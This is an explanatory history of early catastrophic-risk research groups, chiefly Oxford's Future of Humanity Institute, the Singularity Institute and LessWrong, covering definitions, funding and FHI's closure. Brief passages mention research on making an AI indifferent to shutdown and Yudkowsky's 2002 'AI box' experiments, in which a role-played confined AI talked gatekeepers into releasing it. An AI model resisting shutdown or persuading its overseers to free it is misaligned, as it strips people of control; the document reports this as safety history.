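# Early research groups on global catastrophic risk: the Future of Humanity Institute, LessWrong, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and others

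## What did these groups mean by existential and global catastrophic risk, and what came before them?

Research on global catastrophic risk is the study of events that could seriously harm people all over the world, such as pandemics, nuclear wars and asteroid impacts. The gravest of these could end human history. Scientists have warned of individual dangers of this kind since 1945, but the attempt to study them together is much more recent. A few small groups took it up between about 2000 and 2011, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University; the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit that worked on the dangers of artificial intelligence; LessWrong, a web forum about human reasoning; several even smaller think tanks; and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in New York, which drew on professional risk analysis. Much of their vocabulary comes from the Swedish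 philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Oxford institute.

### Two definitions

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by scope and intensity. The scope is personal, local or global, depending on whether the danger affects one person, a local group or all of humankind. The intensity is "endurable" if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if the disaster kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. If it happened, it would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

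The clause about potential extends the definition to disasters that humanity survives. Bostrom split existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people live on but never develop into posthumanity, his word for beings who have outgrown present human limits. In a "shriek", they reach posthumanity but realise only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value. The scheme relies on much of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. It would class a contented world that stopped inventing things as a catastrophe, and a reader who does not share the transhumanist view has less reason to agree.

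Bostrom also held that risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as the first man-made existential risk because the people there could not be certain.

Six years later he and the Belgrade astronomer Milan Cirkovic edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume of essays on a wider class of risks. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) acknowledge that the term has no sharp definition and use it loosely for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They would include a disaster that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic damage, even if some region escaped unharmed, but not one that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake. They deliberately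 leave the threshold between these figures vague. Existential risks are an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks.

Ten million deaths is not a very high threshold, and the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars all exceeded it. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, treated the upper figures as the definition, which is more exact than the editors' wording. Other authors have since set much higher thresholds. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, cite one definition that starts at about a tenth of the world's population.

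### Two cases

In a world of six billion people, the figure Bostrom used in 2003, a pandemic that killed exactly a tenth of the population would leave 600 million dead, sixty times the 2008 threshold of 10 million. It would be a global catastrophe on any of these definitions, but not an existential one, provided that the survivors rebuilt. Bostrom wrote that the worst plagues and wars of the past were tragic for the people they struck but, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

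The proviso about rebuilding matters, though, because the death toll alone doesn't determine which kind of disaster the pandemic was. If so many deaths brought down industrial civilisation, the survivors might never rebuild it, because earlier generations might already have used up the easily reached coal, oil and ores. In that case, the pandemic would have caused a crunch.

Bostrom counted a world dictatorship as an existential risk, even if it killed few people, if its surveillance or mind control could permanently prevent revolt. He listed such a regime among the crunches if it froze progress early, and among the shrieks if it arrived later and permitted only a small part of what a posthuman world could offer. He classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted only ten years as endurable, though horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

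The bloodless dictatorship also qualifies as a *global catastrophic* risk under the full text of the 2008 volume, though it would not by the volume's death count alone. The editors name worldwide tyranny among their examples and treat a permanent and drastic loss in quality of life as equivalent to death. Baum's numerical shorthand could easily leave the dictatorship out.

### The size of the future

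Ranking a nearly bloodless tyranny above 600 million deaths requires an argument about what humanity stands to lose. Bostrom (2003) gave one in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and assumed that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling this space therefore forfeits more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be larger. Assuming 10⁴² operations per second for each star and 10¹⁷ for each brain, he calculated a loss of 10³⁸ lives a century, or about 10²⁹ a second. He cared only that the figures were huge, not that they were exact.

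Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters far more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas human choices can hasten or delay settlement by years or decades at most. If the usable future lasts one billion years, a year's delay wastes a billionth of it, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk wastes a hundredth on average, equal to ten million years of delay. He therefore estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He concluded that, for a standard utilitarian, the instruction to maximise total welfare becomes in practice "Minimize existential risk!"

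The conclusion depends on three premises about value: creating a happy person is a gain, such gains add up across any number of people, and they should not be heavily discounted for lying far in the future. Many philosophers reject the first. Beard and Torres recall Jan Narveson's reply that utilitarians favour making people happy and are neutral about making happy people. Bostrom also considered a view of this sort, on which only people who exist, or who will exist anyway, matter. Extinction would then deprive each living person of about forty years of life. He judged this to be in the same range as world poverty and disease, a very important concern but not a completely dominating one. The stakes rise again if people now alive have even a one per cent chance of living long enough to benefit from space settlement, but then speed matters too, since they may die of old age if caution delays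 it.

Bostrom had already proposed a practical rule in the 2002 paper. He called it "Maxipok", and it says to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb and accepted that other moral aims exist. He also distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so every act has the same worst case under maximin, which would then favour enjoying the present over trying to reduce the risk. Maxipok instead favours acts that make an existential disaster less likely. Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the probability of such a disaster below 25 per cent.

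Maxipok ranks preventing the permanent dictatorship first and counts the pandemic only so far as it makes a lasting collapse more likely. Bostrom and Cirkovic were more guarded in 2008 and wrote that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be "depends very sensitively on controversial issues in value theory". They chose the broader subject of global catastrophic risk to lay a foundation for thinking about big risks in general. Whether or not they intended this, their choice also allowed an expert on nuclear war to contribute without taking a view on the trillions of people not yet born.

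### The forerunners

The earliest organised warnings came from people who had helped to build the atomic bomb. Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, four months after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and put the Doomsday Clock on its cover in 1947. According to *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023), they hoped that an educated public would press politicians to act responsibly. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, with most people dying slowly from radiation. In 1957 Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat began the Pugwash Conferences, which kept scientists from both sides of the Cold War in contact and helped prepare the way for the test ban treaty of 1963 and the biological weapons convention of 1972.

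By the early 1980s, soot had replaced radiation as the greatest worry about nuclear war. Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed in 1980 that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sunlight, and their idea helped prompt research on what burning cities might do. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled the result, a "nuclear winter" in which smoke in the stratosphere ruins harvests around the world. Sagan published the finding in a popular magazine before the scientific paper appeared, to reach politicians and the public.

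Three authors then considered risks beyond nuclear weapons. The philosopher John Leslie surveyed the ways humanity might die out in *The End of the World* (1996). Bill Joy, a computer scientist, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that some new technologies were so dangerous that researchers should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Bostrom doubted that bans on profitable technology could hold. He wanted governments and researchers to slow dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees put civilisation's chance of surviving the century at perhaps 50%. Beard and Torres think this estimate has little scientific value but agree that it drew attention.

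Bostrom and Cirkovic thanked Leslie for awakening their interest in extreme risk and Joy for useful discussions, and Rees wrote the foreword to their book.

### One subject instead of many

Beard and Torres date the field from Bostrom's 2002 paper, arguing that earlier work had tended to take up one scenario at a time. Bostrom was at Yale when it came out, three years before the Oxford institute existed. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, claims that the institute pioneered systematic study, but he worked there for most of its life and is not a neutral judge. Both claims are somewhat overstated, because Leslie had already covered many dangers in one book, as had the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). Even so, scholars in 2002 had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks, as Bostrom complained that year.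 Bostrom contributed a common concept, a classification by outcome and a rule for choosing between efforts, and the institutes later employed people to continue the work.

Bostrom and Cirkovic give several reasons for grouping such different dangers together. Some share a mechanism, as asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war would all fill the upper air with particles and change the climate. The history of nuclear winter research supports this point, since a theory about dinosaurs helped start it. In many disasters, much of the harm comes afterwards, from the breakdown of social order. The same errors of judgement distort estimates of different risks. Money and attention are scarce, so someone has to compare the risks. A specialist in one danger may also not notice that a precaution against it makes another worse.

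### Where the founders met

Several of the people who would run these groups knew one another from an email list run in the 1990s by the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* quotes a list of members from Wikipedia that includes Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught AI theorist behind the Singularity Institute. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough adds Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's earliest hires at Oxford.

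A second list, SL4, split off from the Extropians. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", Yudkowsky's label for the most startling ideas about the future. A participant's memoir on LessWrong, *my recollection of how this all got started*, describes long arguments there over whether a machine with general intelligence would be safe by default. Yudkowsky held that it would be dangerous. The writer is unsure who belonged to which list, so the memoir is better evidence of what was discussed than of who was on each list. The circle also met in person. In April 2001, Bostrom presented an early version of his 2002 paper in Palo Alto at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation.

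### Three waves, and some dates

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves. The first consists of the transhumanists and utilitarians of the early 2000s. The second grew after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, and with its concern for the far future. Researchers in the third wave study how weaknesses in connected systems, such as climate and food supply, can combine to cause disaster, and they don't commit to a single ethical theory. Beard and Torres caution that the waves overlap and that many scholars have moved between them. They include Torres's own work in the third wave, so they are describing a movement from inside it. Up to 2011, their scheme fits the work done in Oxford and California well, but fits the work done in New York rather badly. It lists Seth Baum, who wrote the 2009 review and founded the Global Catastrophic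 Risk Institute, as an early author of the third wave.

They date Yudkowsky's founding of the Singularity Institute to 2005, which is probably wrong. The *Timeline of the rationality community* gives July 2000, with a page reference. The chapter also wrongly puts the Doomsday Clock at five minutes to midnight in 1949, while Beard and Bronson give three. The table therefore uses 2000. For LessWrong, the table follows *Rationalist community*, an online encyclopedia article. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was founded in 2011, just after the decade in which the other groups began.

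| Year | Group | What it was | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute | Nonprofit for research on artificial intelligence | *Timeline of the rationality community* |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Research institute at Oxford University | Sandberg |
| 2006 | Overcoming Bias | Group blog on rationality and the future | Sandberg |
| 2009 | LessWrong | Web forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias | *Rationalist community* |
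| 2011 | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Institute built on risk analysis | Beard and Torres |

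## How did the Future of Humanity Institute begin, and how did it work?

Nick Bostrom came to Oxford in 2003 as a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Academic funders would have been hard to persuade to support an institute for studying humanity's future. Sandberg remarks that they prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that the institute began with none of these. Its money came instead from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had written more than a hundred books and thought humanity faced a "make or break century".

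According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), Bostrom learned from Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who shared his interest in human enhancement, that Martin wanted to pay for research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom put his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, the university seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for donors, and Bostrom won him over by talking earnestly about existential risk. The two men did sit together at a dinner, but Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when and says there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013, so nobody can check the story with him.

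Ough puts Martin's 2005 gift to Oxford at more than £70 million, then the largest in the university's history. The Lifeboat Foundation (2007), a nonprofit that gave Martin an award for the institute's work, put it at $100 million, or about £55 million at the exchange rate of the time. Timelines Wiki records a further pledge of $50 million in 2009, which may explain the difference. The gift set up a school of research institutes, the James Martin 21st Century School (now the Oxford Martin School), and Bostrom's institute was a small part of it. His first grant paid for a few people for three years. Including later extensions, Sandberg counts £1.3 million from the School between 2006 and 2012, less than 2 per cent of £70 million. The School's other institutes worked on specific problems, while Bostrom's group was supposed to identify long-term questions that cut across them.

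### A shelter for generalists

Bostrom wanted to protect his researchers from most academic duties. They did not have to teach, and they held very few planning meetings. In return, they accepted temporary contracts and rooms in Littlegate House, an ugly office building in the centre of Oxford. They shared these offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, founded two years before the institute, whose staff viewed ethics broadly enough to include global policy and future generations.

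Bostrom told Ough that he looked for "brainpower especially", and then for people willing to work on questions with no settled method. Anders Sandberg fitted this description. He had a doctorate in computational neuroscience and had been working on an exhibition about the brain. At his interview in July 2005, he explained some neuroscience to a panel from the philosophy faculty and mentioned that he could design websites. He started in January 2006 and lodged with Bostrom in the house of Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the time. Other early recruits included Rebecca Roache, who worked on the ethics of new technology, and Rafaela Hillerbrand, who studied decisions under risk and uncertainty. Unpaid research associates such as Robin Hanson, whose salary came from an American university, enlarged the group at little cost.

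In the institute's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom called its research agenda "opportunistic", meaning that the staff would choose questions they could analyse and where new insights would do most to help humanity navigate its future. Sandberg recalls that they regularly discussed how to set priorities and accepted that many worthy topics were best left to other people or to a later time. Ideally, they would take up a neglected subject, show that progress was possible, and hand it over once a field had formed.

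The short contracts gave Bostrom similar freedom over staffing. Dismissing anyone at Oxford was almost impossible, so he hired people for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of them. Sandberg thinks this let the institute take chances on unusual candidates and keep the ones who loved the work. It also meant that most of the people the institute trained left.

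### What the money did to the agenda

The institute's first website, in October 2005, announced that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Its first major project, ENHANCE, was much narrower. The project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, examined the ethics and social effects of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve the abilities of healthy people. The Oxford team, drawn from the institute and the Uehiro Centre, studied the enhancement of cognitive abilities such as memory and intelligence. Sandberg says the team produced the "deliverables" that the grant required and tried to protect some time for the questions that really interested them.

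Bostrom had long been a transhumanist, and when the institute opened he named human enhancement as one of its three themes, alongside catastrophic risk and better methods for thinking about the future. Some of the work on enhancement was also philosophically interesting. In 2006 he and Toby Ord, a philosopher who later helped to found effective altruism, published the "reversal test". Suppose someone objects to a drug that would make people slightly more intelligent. The test is to ask whether making people slightly less intelligent would be an improvement. Anyone who rejects both changes needs to explain why the present level is about the best one. Without a good explanation, the objection may come from a bias towards the status quo. The test cannot show that the drug is a good idea, but it makes it harder to oppose the drug without giving a reason.

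Still, a better-funded institute would probably have spent less time on enhancement. Besides Bostrom, the institute had only three salaried researchers in its early years. They felt strong pressure to publish papers that other academics would recognise, and sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in money. The pressure affected recruitment too, since members of the faculty from outside the institute sat on the appointment panels.

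The accounts for these years are patchy. The best figures come from the comments on Sotala (2011), *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a LessWrong post comparing the institute with the Singularity Institute, where readers went through the institute's reports. They found a budget of £203,665 for the first year and £263,113 for the second. In 2008–09 donors gave about £231,000, roughly half of the institute's income. One anonymous philanthropist gave £161,308 of this, about a third of the institute's income. One reader also noticed that the institute seemed to have spent only £135,815 in its second year, but suspected a misreading of the tables. If the figure is right, the institute may have lacked secure funding for a new appointment more than it lacked money overall.

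The small staff published a great deal. Sandberg reports that from November 2005 to July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, with another 32 in preparation, 43 articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations. These counts don't show how much of the work concerned humanity's prospects. Timelines Wiki lists a volume of essays on interpreters of Wittgenstein among the institute's 2007 publications.

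Sandberg concedes that the staff may have done a fair amount of this research to satisfy grants, and that this caused concern about a lack of clear focus. Bostrom said much the same on LessWrong in 2011, when a reader questioned how much donations to the institute would support work on AI risk. He explained that "we have to chase academic funding pots" because too little money came without conditions. He added that it would be unfortunate if private donors held the less relevant work against the institute. Bostrom was asking for money when he wrote this, but the publication record supports his account.

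Sotala shows how long the effect of ENHANCE lasted. The institute's report for 2008 to 2010 highlighted 22 journal articles. Other publications had cited them 59 times, including 39 citations of one review of cognitive enhancement. Two of the three events the institute organised in that period were also on cognitive enhancement. The citation counts are a rough guide at best, because most of the papers were very new, while a draft of the review had been online since 2006.

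For half of this period, Bostrom and Sandberg were the only research staff. Roache was on maternity leave, and Eric Mandelbaum, whom the institute had chosen from more than 170 applicants, had joined only two months before the report came out. One reader complained that Mandelbaum mainly wrote about the philosophy of mind, including a paper on John Locke's answer to a 17th-century puzzle about perception. Carl Shulman, who later wrote papers with Bostrom, estimated that a two-year research post cost about $200,000 and guessed that one in every two or three hires would be as useful as Sandberg or Ord. His guess is close to the share of contracts that Bostrom renewed.

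### Brains and insurers

The protected time allowed some stranger projects. In those years the institute also supported the blog Overcoming Bias, held a conference on global catastrophic risk, and published papers on how to estimate the chances of unprecedented disasters. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 after a two-day workshop in May 2007, best shows the institute's interest in neglected subjects.

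Whole brain emulation means copying the functional structure of a brain into software. Someone would have to scan the brain in sufficient detail, convert the scans into a computational model, and run the model on a powerful enough computer. In principle, this could produce an intelligent machine without anyone first working out how intelligence arises. The roadmap set out the technical advances that each stage would need. It was also relevant to Bostrom's earlier argument about the size of the future, because his estimate of the lives at stake was vastly higher if computers could run human minds.

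The staff issued the roadmap as a technical report. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* explain that they used this format for work too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interest for a journal. By September 2011 other publications had cited the roadmap 15 times, more than any of the highlighted articles except the enhancement review. Sandberg says that the field has remained small but grown steadily, and that many of the "blue-sky visions" of 2007 had become practical reality by a second workshop in 2023. He co-wrote the roadmap and is enthusiastic about the idea, so his assessment is probably generous.

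Peter Taylor, one of the institute's research associates, started the Lighthill Risk Network during the institute's first two years to bring scientists' knowledge of risk to insurers, reinsurers (firms that insure insurers) and the rest of the financial sector. In 2013, the reinsurer Amlin asked the institute to study a risk within the insurance industry itself. Insurers everywhere rely on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, so a mistake in one model could hurt many firms at once. The collaboration produced a scoring system for this kind of risk in 2015.

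Amlin paid £0.9 million, which Sandberg puts at 20 per cent of the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016. He attributes another 20 per cent to private donors and 60 per cent to the Martin School. These shares add up to 100 per cent without the EU money behind ENHANCE, so the breakdown is probably incomplete. Sandberg considers the insurance research useful but not a natural fit, and the staff eventually passed it to another Oxford institute. By then they had settled on AI as their main subject.

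### The turn to AI

Bostrom was interested in AI before the institute began. In the late 1990s he predicted that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024. The institute's staff discussed the risks of AI from the beginning, but for several years AI was not a core part of their published research.

The work on enhancement wound down from about 2010. Academics who wrote about its ethics had settled into fairly fixed positions, and the institute's researchers had come to believe enhancement would matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risk or AI. The EU project had also ended, so no large grant committed them to the subject, though Sandberg does not list this as a reason.

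Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing, because the problem of controlling a machine that could improve itself turned out to be much deeper than he had expected. It became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), about AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. *Superintelligence* argued that high intelligence does not guarantee good motives, and that machines with very different goals could adopt the same dangerous means of achieving them. A study group at the institute discussed drafts of the book and wrote papers on the questions they raised.

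From 14 to 17 January 2011 the institute held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first explicitly about AI. Bostrom's colleagues circulated an early manuscript of the book, and Demis Hassabis spoke for DeepMind, the AI company he had recently co-founded. Sandberg dates the institute's change of direction to about this time. The institute then hired its first technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. In 2010 Armstrong had written a technical report for the institute on how to make an AI indifferent to certain events so that, for example, it would have no reason to stop people from switching it off.

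In September 2011 the Martin School launched a programme on the impacts of future technology, directed by Bostrom. The programme provided £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. (The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of direct funding, so the School presumably counts the programme separately.) The programme's terms were much closer to the institute's interests than those of ENHANCE had been. Even so, its best-known result was the claim that automation might threaten 47 per cent of jobs.

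The staff had worked on enhancement in large part because a grant was available for it, but their research on AI came before the funding. Bostrom had been writing for two years when the new programme began, and the large donations arrived only after *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller. Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. At its largest, the institute had about 40 staff.

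### The closure

As the institute grew, it became more dependent on the Faculty of Philosophy, which had to process its appointments and grants. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In a statement Ord posted on its website, the institute attributed its closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg more bluntly described "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator counted 308 emails to get a single small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

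The delays also affected research. Jan Kulveit led a project at the institute that forecast the spread of Covid-19. He wanted to extend it to the whole world before the second wave, but the extension never happened. Ough reports that a donor offered to pay for it, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to hire outside software engineers.

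Oxford has said little in public about the closure. It told Ough that it decided to close the institute after considering how best to organise its research, as it regularly does, and that it recognised the institute's important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him. It had earlier claimed credit for the institute's work by submitting it to the REF, the national assessment of university research, as the case study *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*.

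A scandal had meanwhile damaged the institute's reputation. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email to the Extropians' list in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. Émile Torres, co-author of the history that divides the field into three waves, had found the email, and Bostrom expected it to become public. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, it also told him that the affair had nothing to do with the institute's closure. The hiring freeze had begun more than two years before the email became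 public.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had worked there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were often petty. In the magazine version of his history, Ough mentions a SIM card that the institute bought for a guest and forgot to cancel, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up a programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thinks it set the institute back by about a year.

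Both sides probably contributed to the breakdown. The institute had outgrown the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the institute, said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in a more conventional academic style, stayed open in the same faculty after the Future of Humanity Institute closed, so the subject matter alone probably did not cause the breakdown.

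Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told Ough that much of its research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. She thinks it is a mistake to treat AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers, because the same institutions and incentives can raise risk throughout society. Ough reports the usual reply, that these shared causes are worth studying but a small institute is unlikely to get quick results from them. This would excuse the choice of topics but does not answer her complaint about quality.

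The staff had partly foreseen how the institute would end. In 2019 they listed threats to its existence, and many of them suggested some form of trouble with the administration. The first failure Sandberg names in his final report is that they did not put enough effort into university politics or friendly relations with the faculty. This was partly a result of the shelter Bostrom had built for his researchers and himself. Sandberg adds that they several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take their messages, and that they kept an informal structure for too long as the institute grew.

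Sandberg says the institute did well to work on important subjects before they became fashionable, bring together people from different disciplines, and hire administrators who understood the purpose of the research. He also concludes that long-term money with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum. The institute's history supports this. It held its first conference on AI when it was funded by modest grants from Martin's school and a few private gifts, but much of the £13.3 million that arrived in 2018 remained unspent because the faculty could not handle so many appointments and then stopped them.

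## How did the Singularity Institute and LessWrong come to catastrophic risk?

The Oxford institute took about six years to make AI its main subject, but the Singularity Institute set out to build AI from the start. Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then 20, founded it on 27 July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose stated in its tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Transhumanists used "the Singularity" for the point at which minds smarter than ours take over invention, after which nobody can say much about the future. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals are compatible with what people want.

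The plans changed quickly. Yudkowsky had published *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000, and by September he declared large parts of it obsolete. In 2001 he finished *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to design such a machine, and the institute began developing Flare, a programming language to help build one. It cancelled Flare in 2003.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

By his own account, Yudkowsky did not understand the danger of AI from the beginning. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how he grew up loving technology and once thought the future was indestructible. He accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but believed that if people survived until the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even after he added Friendliness to his plans, he did not really believe he could fail. He argued for going ahead at full speed, saying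 that less careful projects would otherwise get there first.

In late 2002 he concluded that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have been deadly, so far as the proposal made sense at all. He had spent six years defending his plans when he should have been revising them. He also saw that being the most careful project in the field would not have protected anyone, because a machine with the wrong goals is just as deadly even if a rival's would have been worse. As he put it, he was "not being graded on a curve". He compares the situation to a minefield, where clever arguments for stepping on untested ground don't change whether there is a mine. He decided to stop and admit that he was not ready to write code. He recalls that this was hard to say because AI researchers respected people who had a program, or who at least wanted money to write one.

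The institute's record is broadly consistent with his account, although he wrote it six years after the event and stories of conversion tend to become neater with time. Flare ended a few months after the date he gives, and his main publication of 2004, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, was about what goals a powerful AI should have, not how to program one.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had drawn the wrong conclusion. One commenter, whom another reader addressed as Shane Legg, replied that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He added that this would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the cautious project was unlikely to finish first. (Legg co-founded DeepMind two years later.) The other reader answered that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. The institute itself was somewhat divided. In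 September 2007 it made the AI researcher Ben Goertzel its director of research, and in July 2008 it helped to found OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general intelligence. Google funded eleven interns to work on OpenCog that summer, weeks before Yudkowsky published his post about the need to stop.

The institute was slow to reflect its concern with catastrophic risk in its official purpose. In 2007 it changed the wording to "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AI. It added a general aim, to "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances", only in 2010.

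### Staff, Summits and money

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and some bright programmers. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and in February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. The following winter the venture capitalist Peter Thiel offered to match donations up to $100,000. Under Emerson the institute started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference where scientists, entrepreneurs and futurists discussed AI and other new technologies.

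| Year | Singularity Summit | Other events at the institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford University, 13 May | Thiel joins the board of advisers |
| 2007 | San Francisco Bay Area, 8–9 September | Goertzel becomes director of research |
| 2008 | San Jose, 25 October | A summer programme for interns begins |
| 2009 | New York, 3–4 October | Emerson leaves; Michael Vassar becomes president; a programme for visiting fellows begins |
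| 2010 | San Francisco, 14–15 August | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans offer to match $125,000 in donations |
| 2011 | New York, 15–16 October | Luke Muehlhauser arrives as an intern in April and becomes executive director in November |

The institute had a budget of $541,080 in 2009, according to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) by Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. That was about £345,000, roughly three-quarters of what the Oxford institute received in 2008–09. In November 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Amy Willey Labenz, who had arrived as an intern in September, noticed the discrepancies, and the institute made her chief compliance officer by the end of the year. It later recovered some of the money through legal action.

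It is unclear how far the donors shared the institute's main worry. Supporters had pointed Karnofsky to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive backers, but he found no statement by either man endorsing the case for Friendly AI. He had watched both speak at Summits and suspected that they disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that openness and strong institutions would keep AI safe. Karnofsky was guessing from their speeches, but he may well have been right that they valued the Summits, or ambitious technology, more than the institute's warning about AI.

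### Why teach people to think?

LessWrong's history page traces the turn to rationality to the arguments on SL4. Yudkowsky often complained there that other people could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. He then went largely quiet to work on AI safety, but made less progress than he had hoped. So he went back to teaching the skills he thought the work required, intending to continue until the community could find and train new researchers without him.

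Yudkowsky also used a demonstration to challenge some people's view that a dangerous AI could simply be confined to a computer. Twice in 2002, he played such an AI and tried to talk a volunteer gatekeeper into releasing it, and both gatekeepers did. Two volunteers are not much evidence about a real AI, but they show that a person who intends to keep an AI confined may still be persuaded to release it.

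The history page is unsigned and dates from years later, but Yudkowsky's message to SL4 in April 2003 supports its account. He mentioned plans for a book on rationality that would attract talented people, so recruitment was part of the purpose from early on. His own mistake probably gave him another motive, since he dated the start of his "training as a rationalist" to the moment he recognised it. Yudkowsky had once said he would welcome research on enhancing human intelligence if anyone would pay for it, and a commenter in 2008 concluded that the blog itself was his enhancement project. Another commenter recalled that he had denied this.

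Poor reasoning was also a problem for the study of catastrophic risk in general. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 volume, one on AI and one on the biases that distort judgements about global risks. He spoke on similar lines at the 2009 Summit, where he highlighted the conjunction fallacy, according to the magazine The New Atlantis (2009). People tend to find a story more plausible when it has more details, although every added detail makes the whole story less probable. The magazine's reporter called the example ridiculous, because "plausible" does not mean "probable". The complaint about the wording is fair, but anyone who ranks disasters by how convincing they sound will still overrate those described in the most detail.

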